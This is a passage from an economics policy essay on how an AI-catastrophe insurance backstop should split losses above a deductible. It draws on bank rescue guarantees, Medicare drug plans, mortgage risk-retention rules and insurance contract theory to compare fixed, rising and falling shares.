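The fee may also fail to encourage the precautions that matter most for very large losses. A developer pays it when it trains a model, and the scale stays fixed until the next survey. If the fee depended only on compute, two developers that trained equally large models would pay the same, even if one could shut its model down in an hour and the other needed a week. That would repeat the flaw in the nuclear fees. Trout refers to individual fees, so he may intend the survey to distinguish between developers, but outside experts would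 still need to know how good each company's shutdown system was.

On the undated web page for a research project on backstops, Trout calls predicting losses well enough to charge risk-priced premiums "the critical challenge". He also lists an alternative in which the government requires security measures instead of pricing the risk. Either way, the government has to observe what it wants to reward. A percentage share doesn't require that knowledge in advance, because the government only has to measure the loss after it happens. A share would add nothing if the survey worked perfectly, but the less people trust the survey, the stronger the case for using a share as well.

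### What argues against a large share

If the developer's share were 100%, there would be no backstop, and the developer would face the losses that it could not insure in the first place. This is a reason for the government to set the share lower, even if a higher share always brings the developer's incentives closer to society's.

A high share is costly partly because the developer bears more risk. Parra and Winter prove that when a customer dislikes risk and the insurer cannot observe its care, the best contract is always partial insurance. A fully insured customer is equally well off whether or not a loss occurs, so making it bear a very small part of the loss adds almost no cost from risk but immediately strengthens its incentive to take care. Each further increase in its part costs more, because the cost of bearing risk rises, in the usual approximation, with the square of the amount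 at stake. Doubling the share from 10% to 20% would double the reward for precaution B but roughly quadruple the cost of the risk above the deductible.

This favours a share between zero and 100% but does not settle how large it should be. The right share depends on how much the developer minds risk. Trout treats companies as typically risk-neutral, which is reasonable for ordinary losses but less so for losses that could end the company. In the example, a $200 billion incident would cost the developer $24.5 billion with a 10% share, $63.5 billion with a 30% share and $102.5 billion with a 50% share. Few developers could pay $102.5 billion, so most would be judgment-proof at that share.

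A share also works only as well as the developer judges the risk. Trout argues that founders of technology startups tend to be optimistic and overconfident, and that the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. If the developer in the example believed that a $200 billion incident was a tenth as likely as it really is, it would value its 10% saving from precaution B at $1.8 million a year instead of $18 million, and would no longer spend $10 million on the precaution. A premium doesn't have this weakness, because the developer has to pay it this year even if it thinks the government's estimate of the risk is absurd.

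A long delay before claims arrive can also weaken a share's effect on the developer. Asbestos harmed workers decades before the lawsuits arrived, and Trout points out that deductibles and copayments are useless if the insured company no longer exists when the claims come in. A power grid failure would produce claims within days, but harm from a subtle flaw in medical or engineering advice might take years to appear. By then, even if the developer still existed, its managers would probably have left.

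The objection most specific to AI is that a share makes the developer pay for the loss that a court or agency can prove, which may differ from the harm the developer caused. Trout notes that a company can reduce its liability by destroying records of its negligence, without preventing any accidents. He cites research showing that cyber insurers have helped customers hire lawyers who bury damaging information, and he calls such manoeuvring the worst way for insurance to fail as a form of regulation.

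With only a deductible, a developer whose losses have clearly passed $5 billion saves nothing on the backstop by hiding further losses. With a 10% share, it saves ten cents for every dollar it keeps out of the total. Persuading a court that another company's software caused $50 billion of the damage would save it $5 billion, the same as preventing that damage. A larger share raises the reward for both shifting blame and preventing damage, and the developer will choose whichever is cheaper.

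Some of this fighting would be useful. Victims and their lawyers may inflate their claims, and a developer that has used up its deductible has little reason to resist, since the government pays. A developer that had to pay a share of the losses above the deductible would have a reason to challenge bad claims. But it would have the same reason to challenge good ones, and victims might wait years for their money.

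Hidden incidents are a more serious problem, because everyone else loses the chance to learn from them. A percentage share gives developers a reason to hide incidents, but so do deductibles (for small incidents), premiums that rise after a reported problem, and fear for a company's reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and the case began to expose poor practices on both sides. According to Trout, other plant owners then pressed the two companies to settle, to spare the industry further embarrassment.

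The government can reduce the problem by making the developer liable without proof of negligence. Trout favours clear and strict liability because it leaves less for lawyers to argue about. A backstop's provider could also refuse to pay if the developer concealed an incident, though the threat would be hard to carry out when victims were waiting for the money. Without rules like these, a share high enough to justify spending on expensive precautions would also give the developer reason to spend heavily on lawyers.

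### Whether a share is only the absence of insurance

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that cost-sharing deserves any credit as a safety measure. As Trout reports their argument, deductibles and copayments are simply the parts of a loss that the customer hasn't insured, not a tool for reducing the moral hazard that insurance creates. If the government covers 90% of a loss, the customer has its ordinary incentives for the other 10% and weakened ones for the rest, and cost-sharing does nothing to restore them.

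Trout concedes that they have a point but calls the argument misleading, because people's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to their cover. A small payment can have a large effect if it pushes someone past a threshold, or adds enough friction to stop competing customers from cutting corners one after another. He cites a review of the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, an American trial that gave families health plans with different levels of cost-sharing.

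In the example, the developer's gain from precaution B rises in proportion to its share, as Abraham and Schwarcz's argument implies. But a small share can still be enough, because the developer must buy either the whole shutdown system or none of it. If the system costs $10 million a year, a developer with a 5% share won't buy it and one with a 6% share will. Society then gets the full $180 million benefit, even though the government still covers 94% of the loss above the deductible. This depends on the precaution being cheap relative to its benefit. If it cost $100 million a year, the share would have to exceed 55%.

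The evidence from patients is less helpful, because a family deciding whether to see a doctor faces a small, certain charge on the day, while an AI developer faces a small chance of a huge charge, perhaps years away. Small charges may change patients' behaviour partly because they are immediate.

Abraham and Schwarcz also assume that an uninsured customer bears the whole loss, which isn't true of a judgment-proof company. An uninsured developer worth $30 billion loses $30 billion whether it causes $100 billion of damage or $200 billion. Under the backstop with a 10% share, it would pay $14.5 billion in the first case and $24.5 billion in the second. For losses that large, the backstop gives the developer more reason to limit the damage than it would have without insurance.

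### The bank guarantees of 2008 and 2009

The US government used this combination of a large first loss and a 10% share when it rescued Citigroup, then one of the largest banks in the world, in November 2008. Depositors and lenders were abandoning the bank, and officials negotiated the rescue over a weekend. Citigroup asked the government to guarantee all the losses on a $306 billion pool of loans and securities, according to *Extraordinary Financial Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011), an audit by SIGTARP, the special inspector general for the bank rescue programme. The government refused and made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Under the final terms, Citigroup would bear the first $39.5 billion of losses on a pool of about $301 billion, plus 10% of any further losses.

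Officials put the expected loss on the pool at $37 billion, slightly less than the first loss. An official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York said that the terms reassured markets "even though the risk really remained with Citigroup". If the entire pool had become worthless, Citigroup would have lost $65.7 billion, about $26 billion of it through the 10% share.

SIGTARP describes the 10% share as a further protection for taxpayers, but it could also have affected Citigroup's behaviour. The bank already owned the loans, so it could no longer avoid the risk of making them, but it could still affect the losses through how it collected payments, renegotiated with borrowers and timed its sales. It was in a similar position to a developer that can only limit the damage.

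Besides leaving Citigroup with a share of the losses, the government required it to manage the pool under rules the government approved and to report on it regularly. If losses passed $27 billion, the government could demand new managers, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Guarantees and Contingent Payments in TARP and Related Programs* (2009). That threshold was well below the point at which the government would have had to pay anything. A comparable rule for AI would let the government send in its own response team while losses were still below the developer's deductible.

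Citigroup also paid a premium of about $7.1 billion in preferred shares with an 8% dividend. Officials calculated it from the pool's risk at the start, so better management later would not have lowered it. In the formula, c was 10% and p was about zero for everything the bank did after signing. If losses had passed the first $39.5 billion, the bank would have saved ten cents for each further dollar of loss it prevented.

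The losses stayed far below the deductible. The Congressional Oversight Panel reported that the pool had lost about $5.3 billion by June 2009, and the guarantee ended that December without costing the government anything. The 10% share never took effect, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have worked. SIGTARP found that the rescue as a whole had increased moral hazard, because the government had shown that it would not let a bank of that size fail. A 10% share of the losses on one pool could do little to reduce that moral hazard.

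The Citigroup guarantee shows how hard it can be to agree on a loss, even on loans that a bank holds on its own books. The two sides disagreed about the value of trades that partly offset the pool's losses, and the Congressional Oversight Panel reports that they settled on a round $1 billion. They replaced about $100 billion of the assets first proposed and took almost a year to agree on the final list, partly because Citigroup's computer systems could not supply the necessary information. After an AI disaster, the parties would have to value lost business, corrupted data and injuries across thousands of victims, and far more money would depend on each valuation.

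The UK Treasury offered Royal Bank of Scotland a similar arrangement in 2009. Under the final terms, the bank would bear the first £60 billion of losses on a £282 billion pool of assets and 10% of any further losses. The British government said it wanted the bank to have a stake in losses above the first £60 billion so that it would try to keep them down. Royal Bank of Scotland left the scheme in October 2012 without having made a claim, so its 10% share was never tested either. The government also owned most of the bank by then, so taxpayers would have borne much of the bank's share of losses as well as their own.

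### Medicare's drug benefit

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, routinely uses such a share in its drug plans. Private insurers run the plans, and the government reimburses them for part of the cost of patients with very high drug bills. Until 2023, once a patient's spending passed a yearly threshold, Medicare paid 80% of further costs, the plan paid 15% and the patient paid 5%.

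The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended in 2016 that the government cut its share to 20%. It argued that plans had too little reason to control the costs of their most expensive patients. Drug makers also paid the plans rebates, so an expensive drug with a large rebate could leave a plan better off financially than a cheaper one. The commission also proposed raising the fixed amount that Medicare pays plans for each member, so that plans would receive about the same subsidy on average but keep more of any savings they made.

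Congress adopted a version of this in 2022. Patients stopped paying their 5% in 2024. In 2025 the plans' share above the threshold rose to 60%, and Medicare's share fell to 20% for brand-name drugs and 40% for most generics. Manufacturers pay the other 20% for brand-name drugs.

Plans responded by raising their average monthly bid, the amount a plan says it needs to cover a typical member, from about $64 for 2024 to about $179 for 2025. Some of that increase reflects a new $2,000 limit on what patients pay in a year, which also began in 2025 and left plans with more of the bill. To hold down premiums, the government then gave plans that sell only drug cover an extra subsidy and took back part of the risk it had just transferred, by agreeing to absorb more of any unexpected losses they made in the first year.

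The higher bids show that the plans took the new share seriously, but not that the plans have reduced the cost of the most expensive patients. Because so many changes came at once, it will be hard to tell how much of any later saving came from the share.

The commission's idea of pairing a higher share with a fixed payment would also work for AI. If a government wanted developers to bear 20% of losses above the deductible without being worse off on average, it could cut their premiums by a fixed amount, and the reward for precaution B would still double. The 60% figure would suit AI less well. A drug plan covers thousands of patients who fall ill separately, so one very expensive patient has little effect on its total costs for the year. The developer in the example would face its share all at once, and 60% of the losses above the deductible in a $200 billion incident would be $117 billion.

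## Whether the share stays with the developer

A 10% share gives a developer a reason to limit a disaster only if the developer ends up paying it. In the example, precaution B, the shutdown system that cuts a $200 billion loss to $20 billion, was worth $18 million a year to a developer that kept its share. If the developer passes the share on to an insurer or investor, that saving goes to them instead. They can't install a shutdown system in the developer's data centre themselves, so they can preserve the developer's incentive only by charging it less for having one or by refusing to cover a developer that doesn't.

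### Insurance and reinsurance

The simplest way for a developer to pass on its share is to insure it. In the example, the share costs $24 million a year on average, so an insurer that took on all of it would expect to pay that much. Precaution B would cut the insurer's expected cost to $6 million.

Let h be the fraction of its share that the developer insures, and q the fraction of any change in the insurer's expected cost that returns to the developer through its premium. Leaving aside any premium the government charges, the developer then bears

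c[(1 − h) + hq]

of each dollar above the deductible. If it insures everything and the insurer passes back half, a 10% share works like a 5% share. Precaution B is then worth $9 million a year, and the developer would not pay $10 million for it. If the government let it insure only half of the share, the developer would bear 7.5%, and B would be worth $13.5 million.

Trout lists tools insurers can use besides price, including inspections, safety conditions, private safety codes and refusing claims after gross negligence. An insurer that stood to save $18 million a year from precaution B would have good reason to make it a condition of the policy. In Trout's framework, insurance reduces harm overall only when such efforts outweigh the carelessness that the cover encourages. The cases he draws on include both outcomes, and in some of them insurers underpriced the risk to win customers.

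A policy with a low limit would leave the developer with an incentive to prevent very large losses. If an insurer agreed to pay the first $1.5 billion of the developer's share, it would cover the whole share of a $20 billion loss. The developer would still pay ten cents of each dollar of loss above $20 billion, and precaution B would still be worth $18 million a year to it. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is about 1.5% of the developer's $19.5 billion share of a $200 billion loss. For now, private insurers couldn't take over much of the share even if the government allowed it.

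An insurer may also pass the risk to a reinsurer, as insurers in the US terrorism programme do with their own losses. Each transfer puts another company between whoever bears the loss and the engineers who could prevent it.

### Catastrophe bonds

A developer could also sell the risk to investors. In the catastrophe bonds that AI Frontiers describes, investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly return called a coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, some or all of the money goes toward the losses, and the investors don't get it back.

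Part of the coupon would depend on an independent safety rating, the Catastrophic Risk Index, so a safer developer would pay less. Developers would have to publish risk data and submit to audits. Bond investors have little direct contact with a developer, so q would depend almost entirely on how well the index tracked the risk.

The bond's effect on the developer's incentives also depends on what triggers the payout. If the bond pays whatever damages a court awards, it works much like insurance, and the developer saves nothing by limiting losses the bond covers. A "parametric" bond pays a fixed amount after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. The payout is the same whether the resulting loss is $20 billion or $200 billion, so the developer still saves ten cents for each dollar of damage it prevents. However, it has less reason to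 prevent the triggering event, and the payout may not match the loss. A third type pays when AI losses across the industry pass a set level. AI Frontiers warns that this could weaken incentives by spreading the cost of one developer's failure across the others.

Price would discourage many developers from using these bonds. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and want a coupon of 10% to 14%, which is five to seven times the expected loss. At those rates, the developer in the example would pay $120 million to $168 million a year to transfer a share that costs it an average of $24 million a year. AI Frontiers also expects the first bonds to raise only $350 million to $500 million across five developers, but thinks the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

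### Captives, subsidiaries and customer contracts

A captive is an insurance company owned by the company it insures. If a developer fully funds its own captive, any payout is still the developer's money, so its incentive to avoid losses doesn't change. But no outsider has examined the risk, which makes a captive a poor substitute for an independent insurer. Trout would exclude captives with a single owner from the compulsory insurance he proposes. A mutual falls between a captive and an independent insurer. If five developers owned one equally, each would bear a fifth of its own insured losses, and the other four would have a reason to inspect that developer.

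A thinly funded subsidiary is worse, because the incentive disappears without passing to anyone who can price the risk. Suppose the developer runs its model through a subsidiary with $1 billion. An incident costing more than that would bankrupt the subsidiary before it had paid the $5 billion deductible. If the courts didn't make the parent company pay, neither the deductible nor the share would have any effect on losses above $1 billion. The government could prevent this by making the parent guarantee both payments or by requiring the money in advance.

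A developer's contracts can move losses to customers in two ways. They can limit what customers may claim from the developer, as OpenAI's standard terms do, or require customers to reimburse it for other people's claims. Suppose $50 billion of a $200 billion loss fell on businesses that had signed away nearly all their claims. The developer's payment would fall from $24.5 billion to about $19.5 billion, even though the incident did the same damage.

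Some customers would respond by watching the developer. A large bank can test a model, negotiate better terms or buy from a competitor. Trout expects this kind of market pressure to work best when a product harms the people who buy it. A small business can do little but accept the terms. Customers also control how they use a model, so leaving them some of the loss may make them more careful. But they can't improve the developer's monitoring or order a worldwide shutdown, and some victims, such as a household that loses power, aren't customers and have no contract to negotiate.

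### How mortgage lenders passed on their risk

Mortgage lending offers the best evidence on what happens when companies sell the risks they create. In a securitisation, a company called the sponsor pools many loans and sells investors securities that pay out as the borrowers repay. Junior securities absorb losses before senior ones. A lender that sells its loans this way has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay, and many people blamed this for the bad mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis. The economist Paul Willen disagrees, arguing that banks and other intermediaries had kept too much mortgage risk.

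For commercial mortgages, which finance offices, shops and apartment buildings, sponsors had long sold the riskiest slice to specialist investors. These investors examined the loans, could ask the sponsor to remove the worst ones, and could appoint the company that dealt with troubled borrowers. The risk therefore went to investors with the knowledge and power to limit it.

That arrangement weakened once the specialists could pass the risk on too. Before the crisis, they commonly resold the riskiest slices into collateralised debt obligations, which repackage securities for other investors. Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi (2019), in *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation*, cite evidence that even the senior securities performed worse on average in deals whose riskiest slices were resold this way.

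After the crisis, governments required someone to keep part of the risk. The EU introduced a 5% minimum in 2011. US agencies adopted theirs in a joint rule, the SEC's *Credit Risk Retention* (2014), and it took effect for commercial mortgages in December 2016. Sponsors can keep a first-loss slice, which works like a deductible, or a "vertical" slice of 5% of every security in the deal, which works like coinsurance with no deductible. US sponsors can also combine the two.

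In a $1 billion pool, ignoring the difference between market and face value, the holder of a $50 million first-loss slice pays all losses up to $50 million and nothing after that. The holder of a 5% vertical slice pays 5% of every loss. If losses reach $200 million, the first holder has lost $50 million and the second $10 million, but only the second would lose more if losses grew.

The US rule, set out in the eCFR's *Transfer of Risk Retention*, also restricts how a sponsor can get rid of the slice. The sponsor can't sell it outside its corporate group or buy a financial contract that offsets the slice's losses. It can't use the slice as security for a loan unless the lender can also claim its other assets. Otherwise, the sponsor could borrow against the slice and, if the slice became worthless, leave the lender with the loss. The sponsor may hedge against changes in interest rates and exchange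 rates, which don't depend on how careful it is.

The sponsor may also hedge with a market index if the deal makes up no more than 10% of the index and all the sponsor's deals together make up no more than 20%. A similar exception for AI would probably be of little use, because a handful of developers would account for most of any index of AI losses.

Under the EU rule, as set out in ESMA's *Article 6 Risk retention*, a shell company that exists only to securitise loans does not qualify as the originator that keeps the 5%. In its 2026 position on reforming the rules, the European Parliament called this test an important safeguard against loopholes but wanted it adjusted so that it would not obstruct suitable businesses. An AI backstop would need an equivalent test for subsidiaries.

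Both systems have gaps. The US rule exempts many home loans, though these loans were central to the crisis. In 2018 a US court also freed from the rule managers who buy company loans on the open market and package them for investors, according to Orrick's *OCC proposes amendments to public welfare investment, credit risk retention* (2026). An AI backstop could face similar disputes over who counts as the developer, especially when one company trains a model and another modifies and sells it.

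### When a first-loss slice stops working

Fender and Mitchell (2009), in *Incentives and Tranche Retention in Securitisation*, compare the two kinds of slice in a mathematical model. A lender can pay to screen borrowers, which replaces some bad borrowers with good ones. The economy then does well or badly, with equal probability in their main numerical example. In good times, all good borrowers repay and 5% of bad ones default. In a downturn, all bad borrowers and 5% of good ones default.

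Replacing a bad borrower with a good one therefore lowers the chance of default by 95 percentage points in a downturn, but by only 5 points in good times. The average is 50 points, so a lender that kept the whole pool would expect to gain half a loan's repayment from each replacement.

Suppose the lender keeps only a first-loss slice worth 15% of the pool, which a downturn would wipe out even with screening. Screening then benefits the lender only in good times, when it makes little difference. The lender's average gain is half of 5%, or 2.5% of the repayment. A 5% vertical slice also gives it 2.5%, which is 5% of the full 50% gain. In this example, the vertical slice provides the same incentive at a third of the size.

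The result depends on how likely a downturn is. If the chance of one is 25% instead of 50%, the vertical slice has to be between 13% and 14% of the pool to match the first-loss slice. Fender and Mitchell call the first-loss slice a "fair weather" device, but if it is thick enough to survive a downturn, the lender screens as carefully as if it had kept every loan.

They also consider a slice just above the first-loss one. If losses in a downturn stopped somewhere inside that slice, a vertical slice would have to be 95% of the pool to match it in the main example. For AI, the equivalent would be for the developer to pay in full for a band of losses well above zero. But the government would have to guess where the losses from a disaster would stop, with much less evidence than a mortgage lender has.

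A $5 billion deductible has the same weakness as the first-loss slice when an incident is certain to cost more than that. The comparison is inexact because an AI developer influences whether a disaster happens and how large it becomes, while a lender can't cause or prevent a recession. It fits best when the size of a loss depends mostly on things the developer doesn't control, such as how many hospitals and banks rely on the same model.

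### What the 5% rules did to loans

*The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (Furfine, 2018) studied 62,155 US commercial mortgages that sponsors securitised between January 2014 and March 2018. About a fifth were in deals that became subject to the 5% rule. The rest were in exempt deals, guaranteed by government-backed companies such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The paper compared how the two groups changed when the rule took effect, so that anything affecting both equally, such as a general rise in interest rates, would cancel out.

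Loans under the rule became safer and more expensive relative to the exempt loans. The ratio of the loan to the property's value was 3.6 percentage points lower, and the property's income covered the payments by a wider margin. Interest rates were 0.47 percentage points higher. After allowing for these differences, the loans were almost 5 percentage points less likely to be in trouble or on a watchlist by June 2018.

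That last figure is less reliable than the others. Only 4.6% of loans were in trouble or on a watchlist, most of those borrowers were still paying on time, and the newest loans were a few months old. Nearly 90% of the exempt loans were for apartment buildings, compared with about a fifth of the others, but the main pattern also appeared among apartment loans alone. *The Effect of Risk Retention Rules on CMBS Loan Underwriting* (Sah and Singh, 2025) also found a significant effect on lending standards in 63,153 loans from 2010 to 2019.

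Furfine found no clear difference between first-loss and vertical slices in the full sample. This is a weak test of Fender and Mitchell's prediction, because the sample period did not include a downturn that wiped out first-loss slices. US sponsors who choose a first-loss slice for commercial mortgages can sell it to one or two specialist buyers, who must review every loan and hold the slice for at least five years. Flynn and colleagues found that these sponsors always sold it. Investors accepted yields 0.07 to 0.10 percentage points lower on these deals, which suggests they trusted the loans more.

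A European study, *The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior* (Hibbeln and Osterkamp, 2020), is more relevant to limiting losses after something goes wrong. Hibbeln and Osterkamp followed 2.4 million home loans in 156 deals. They compared loans from the same lender at the same time, some in deals where the lender had kept at least 5% and some in deals where it hadn't. The lenders continued to manage the loans in both cases.

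Lenders that had kept a stake had fewer defaults and lost less when a borrower defaulted. The amount outstanding at default was about €16,000 lower, and they recovered about 11 percentage points more of it, though the evidence for the recovery figure is weaker. Losses were about €112 lower per loan per year. This is the closest evidence that a small share can encourage something like precaution B.

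The lenders were not assigned to the two groups at random, and most deals without a stake dated from before the EU rule. Hibbeln and Osterkamp therefore also matched each loan with its most similar counterpart. Among the matched loans, 2.3% of those with a stake were behind on payments, compared with 3.8% of those without. Before matching, borrowers whose loans had a stake had seemed to stay behind for a year less than the others. After matching, the difference was only about a month and could easily be due to chance.

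### Whether developers should be allowed to insure the share

A ban on insuring the share makes most sense for care that outsiders can't observe or price in advance, such as a quick response to an incident, because a private insurer's premium can't reward that care any better than the government's can. A ban also avoids relying on insurers that might underprice the risk or resell it. The European lenders show that companies may respond even to a 5% stake.

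The case for letting developers insure their share is strongest when the developer misjudges the risk or can't pay. An overconfident developer might turn down precaution B, but an insurer with a better estimate of the risk could require it. A developer worth $10 billion would pay nothing more once losses passed $55 billion, while an insurer with enough money would still have a reason to limit them. If this insurance were banned, only the government and the victims would have a reason to limit losses beyond that point.

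Trout's proposal is a good version of this second approach. He wants a law that would lead to a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, covering the few leading developers against catastrophes. It would have no rivals to undercut, and it could apply what it learned from one developer's near miss to the others. But it would need far more capital than today's AI insurers have.

The American rule for commercial mortgages suggests a compromise. A government could let a developer insure up to half its share with an approved insurer. The insurer would have to inspect the developer's systems first and keep the risk for several years, and it could insist on precautions. The developer would still bear at least 5% of losses above the deductible, and the insurer would have a reason to check the developer's work. Forbidding the insurer to resell the risk would preserve that reason, but it would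 also reduce the cover available, because insurers rely on reinsurance to take on very large losses.

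## Fixed, rising and falling shares

So far the developer in the example has paid the same 10% of every dollar above its deductible. A government could instead charge a percentage that rises with the loss, so that the developer has most at stake in the worst disasters. Or it could charge a percentage that falls as the loss grows, so that the worst disasters are less likely to bankrupt the company.

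A fair comparison of fixed, rising and falling shares keeps the developer's average cost the same. A fixed 10% share costs the developer an average of $2.4 billion per incident on top of the deductible. A rising share of 5% on losses between $5 billion and $50 billion and 13% on losses above $50 billion has the same average cost, as does a falling share of 15% on the lower range and 7% on the upper.

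Two more precautions illustrate the effect of choosing a fixed, rising or falling share. Precaution C cuts the $200 billion loss to $100 billion, perhaps because the developer keeps half its customers on a separate system. Precaution D cuts the $20 billion loss to $10 billion, perhaps because the developer notices mid-sized incidents sooner.

| | Fixed 10% | Rising, 5% then 13% | Falling, 15% then 7% | Value to society |
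|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays after a $20 billion loss | $6.5 billion | $5.75 billion | $7.25 billion | |
| Developer pays after a $200 billion loss | $24.5 billion | $26.75 billion | $22.25 billion | |
| Precaution A, a year | $28 million | $28 million | $28 million | $136 million |
| Precaution B, a year | $18 million | $21 million | $15 million | $180 million |
| Precaution C, a year | $10 million | $13 million | $7 million | $100 million |
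| Precaution D, a year | $3 million | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | $30 million |

Precaution A halves the chance of every incident, so it halves the developer's average payment, which is the same under all three schedules. The other precautions only make incidents smaller, and their value depends on the percentage applied to the dollars they remove. The rising share is 13% for the dollars C removes, between $100 billion and $200 billion, and 5% for the dollars D removes, between $10 billion and $20 billion.

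Suppose C costs $8 million a year and D costs $2 million. Under the fixed share the developer buys both. Under the rising share it buys only C, and under the falling share only D. If the costs were $12 million and $4 million, the developer would buy neither under the fixed share, but it would still buy C under the rising share and D under the falling share. Concentrating the share on some losses can therefore lead the developer to buy a precaution that it would not buy under a fixed share, while weakening its incentive to buy another.

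The fixed share has the advantage of treating precautions evenly. It gives the developer a tenth of what society gains from each of C and D. A government that doesn't know which precautions are cheap, or which developers neglect, has little reason to favour one part of the range over another.

All three schedules also discourage the developer from replacing frequent losses with rarer, larger ones. Moving every customer onto a single system was profitable with only a deductible, but it would raise the developer's expected payments by $35 million a year under the falling share, $43 million under the fixed share and $51 million under the rising share.

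### When a large loss is evidence of carelessness

Holmström's theory offers a way to choose between the schedules, because it ties the customer's payment to how strongly a loss suggests carelessness.

Parra and Winter state this as an equation. Let f(L) be the probability density of a loss of size L, and let fₐ(L) be the change in that density when the customer takes slightly more care. If W(L) is what the customer has left after paying the premium and its part of the loss, the best contract satisfies

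u′(W(L)) × [1 + μ fₐ(L)/f(L)] = λ.

Here u′ is how much the customer values one more dollar, and μ and λ are positive constants. The ratio fₐ/f is negative for losses that care makes less likely. The further below zero it is, the stronger the evidence of carelessness, and the less money the customer should be left with.

The equation gives a definite schedule once we choose a form for u. With logarithmic utility, where doubling the customer's wealth is always worth the same to it, u′(W) is 1/W. The equation then rearranges to

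R(L) = constant − (μ/λ) × fₐ(L)/f(L).

The retained loss rises in proportion to the evidence, so the marginal share, which is the fraction of each extra dollar of loss that the developer bears, depends on how much evidence that dollar adds. The share should be constant if each extra billion dollars of loss adds the same amount of evidence, and it should fall if each adds less than the one before.

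The table applies this to three assumptions about how care changes the losses. The cases are calculated from Parra and Winter's condition and are not their results. A prime marks how much a quantity changes with a little more care.

| What care changes | Chance that a loss exceeds L | fₐ/f | Best marginal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average, m, of an exponential distribution | e^(−L/m) | (m′/m²)(L − m) | Constant |
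| The thickness of a Pareto tail, set by α | (s/L)^α | α′[1/α − ln(L/s)] | Falls as 1/L |
| The scale, s, of a Pareto tail | (s/L)^α | αs′/s | Zero |

If losses follow an exponential distribution, very large ones are extremely rare. In that case, if care lowers the average loss, the evidence of carelessness grows linearly with the size of the loss, so the customer should pay the same percentage however large the loss is, at least until it runs out of money.

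A Pareto distribution has a much thicker tail. A higher α makes the tail thinner, and if care raises α, each doubling of the loss adds the same amount of evidence about the developer's care. The insurer then learns no more when a loss grows from $100 billion to $200 billion than when it grows from $20 billion to $40 billion, although the first increase is five times as large. If 10% were the right share at $20 billion, it would fall to 2% at $100 billion and 1% at $200 billion. As the loss rose from $20 billion to $200 billion, the developer would pay another $4.6 billion, compared with $18 billion under a fixed 10% share.

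More surprisingly, a deductible is also enough in a Pareto tail when care reduces the scale of losses, although a share would seem well suited to rewarding such care. This kind of care shrinks every loss by the same percentage, which in a Pareto tail makes all large losses less likely in the same proportion. Carelessness therefore raises the chances of a $50 billion loss and a $200 billion loss by the same factor, so the larger loss is no better evidence of carelessness than the smaller one. In the tail, reducing the scale of losses has the same effect as reducing only the chance of an accident.

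Some AI precautions probably reduce all losses in proportion, while others mainly thin the tail. Releasing a model to half as many customers might halve the damage from any fault in it, for example, while a rehearsed shutdown matters most in incidents that would otherwise last for days. Judging by the worked example, AI losses look more like a Pareto distribution than an exponential one. One incident in ten costs $200 billion in the example. Under an exponential distribution with the same average, $27.2 billion, only about one in 1,600 would cost at least that much.

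This argument therefore tends to favour a falling share, but that conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions. For instance, a customer more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies should pay a rising share of exponentially distributed losses. A larger loss can also be weaker evidence of carelessness than a smaller one. In an example from Parra and Winter, the possible losses are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their respective probabilities are 10%, 40%, 10% and 40% for a careless customer, and 40%, 10%, 40% and 10% for a careful one. Under the best contract, the customer pays more for a loss of 2 than for a loss of 3.

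Precaution B creates the same difficulty in the worked example. It turns $200 billion incidents into $20 billion ones, which raises the chance of a $20 billion incident from 30% to 40%. A $20 billion loss is therefore weak evidence that the developer installed the shutdown system, while a $200 billion loss proves that it did not. If only this evidence mattered, the developer should pay less after a $20 billion incident than after a $2 billion one, and a great deal after a $200 billion one. No government would want the payment to fall as losses rise from $2 billion to $20 billion, because a developer might let a small incident grow to save money. The large payment after a $200 billion incident, however, is an argument for a rising share.

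*Variance Contracts* (Chi, Zhou and Zhuang, 2020) gives a separate argument for a falling share that does not depend on incentives to take care. In its model, the insurer limits how much its payments can vary. When that limit affects the contract, the best contract is coinsurance above a deductible, and the deductible disappears if the premium equals the expected payout. The customer's share falls as losses grow if the customer is "prudent", which in economics means inclined to take precautions against future risk. The model can explain why a customer would want a falling share, but not how that share would affect the customer's behaviour, because it takes the chances of different losses as given.

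### If the developer does not mind risk

Holmström's customer dislikes risk, so the best contract spreads the penalty over many losses instead of concentrating it on a few. In 1990 the economist Robert Innes studied an entrepreneur who doesn't mind risk but can't lose more than they have. The entrepreneur borrows from an investor, who can't see how hard the entrepreneur works. Because the entrepreneur doesn't mind risk, the best contract puts the whole penalty on the outcomes that are the strongest evidence of poor effort. If worse outcomes are always stronger evidence, the penalty falls on the worst outcomes, and the entrepreneur keeps everything when profits pass a certain level and nothing when they don't.

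The equivalent for an AI developer would be to pay nothing until losses reached a critical size and then hand over the entire company, which is the most extreme form of a rising share. This would be dangerous because one more dollar of recorded loss could cost the developer everything it owned, and it would do almost anything to keep that dollar out of the total.

Innes also solved a version in which the investor's return cannot fall when profits rise, which rules out such a jump. The best contract is then ordinary debt. Entrepreneurs bear every dollar of a shortfall until they have nothing left, and the investor bears the rest. The equivalent backstop would have a deductible as large as the developer's remaining wealth, and the developer would pay no share of losses above it. Innes's work therefore supports taking the most from developers after the worst disasters, but without the jump it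 does not support a percentage that rises with the loss.

Which theory fits depends on the developer. A company with widely diversified shareholders comes close to meeting Innes's assumption, while a founder whose fortune is in the company more closely resembles Holmström's customer. Neither theory covers developers that misjudge the risk or legal disputes over the size of the loss.

### Practical arguments for each schedule

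The main practical argument for a falling share is that the developer is more likely to be able to pay it. A developer worth $25 billion would run out of money and become judgment-proof once losses passed about $187 billion under the rising share, $205 billion under the fixed share and $239 billion under the falling share.

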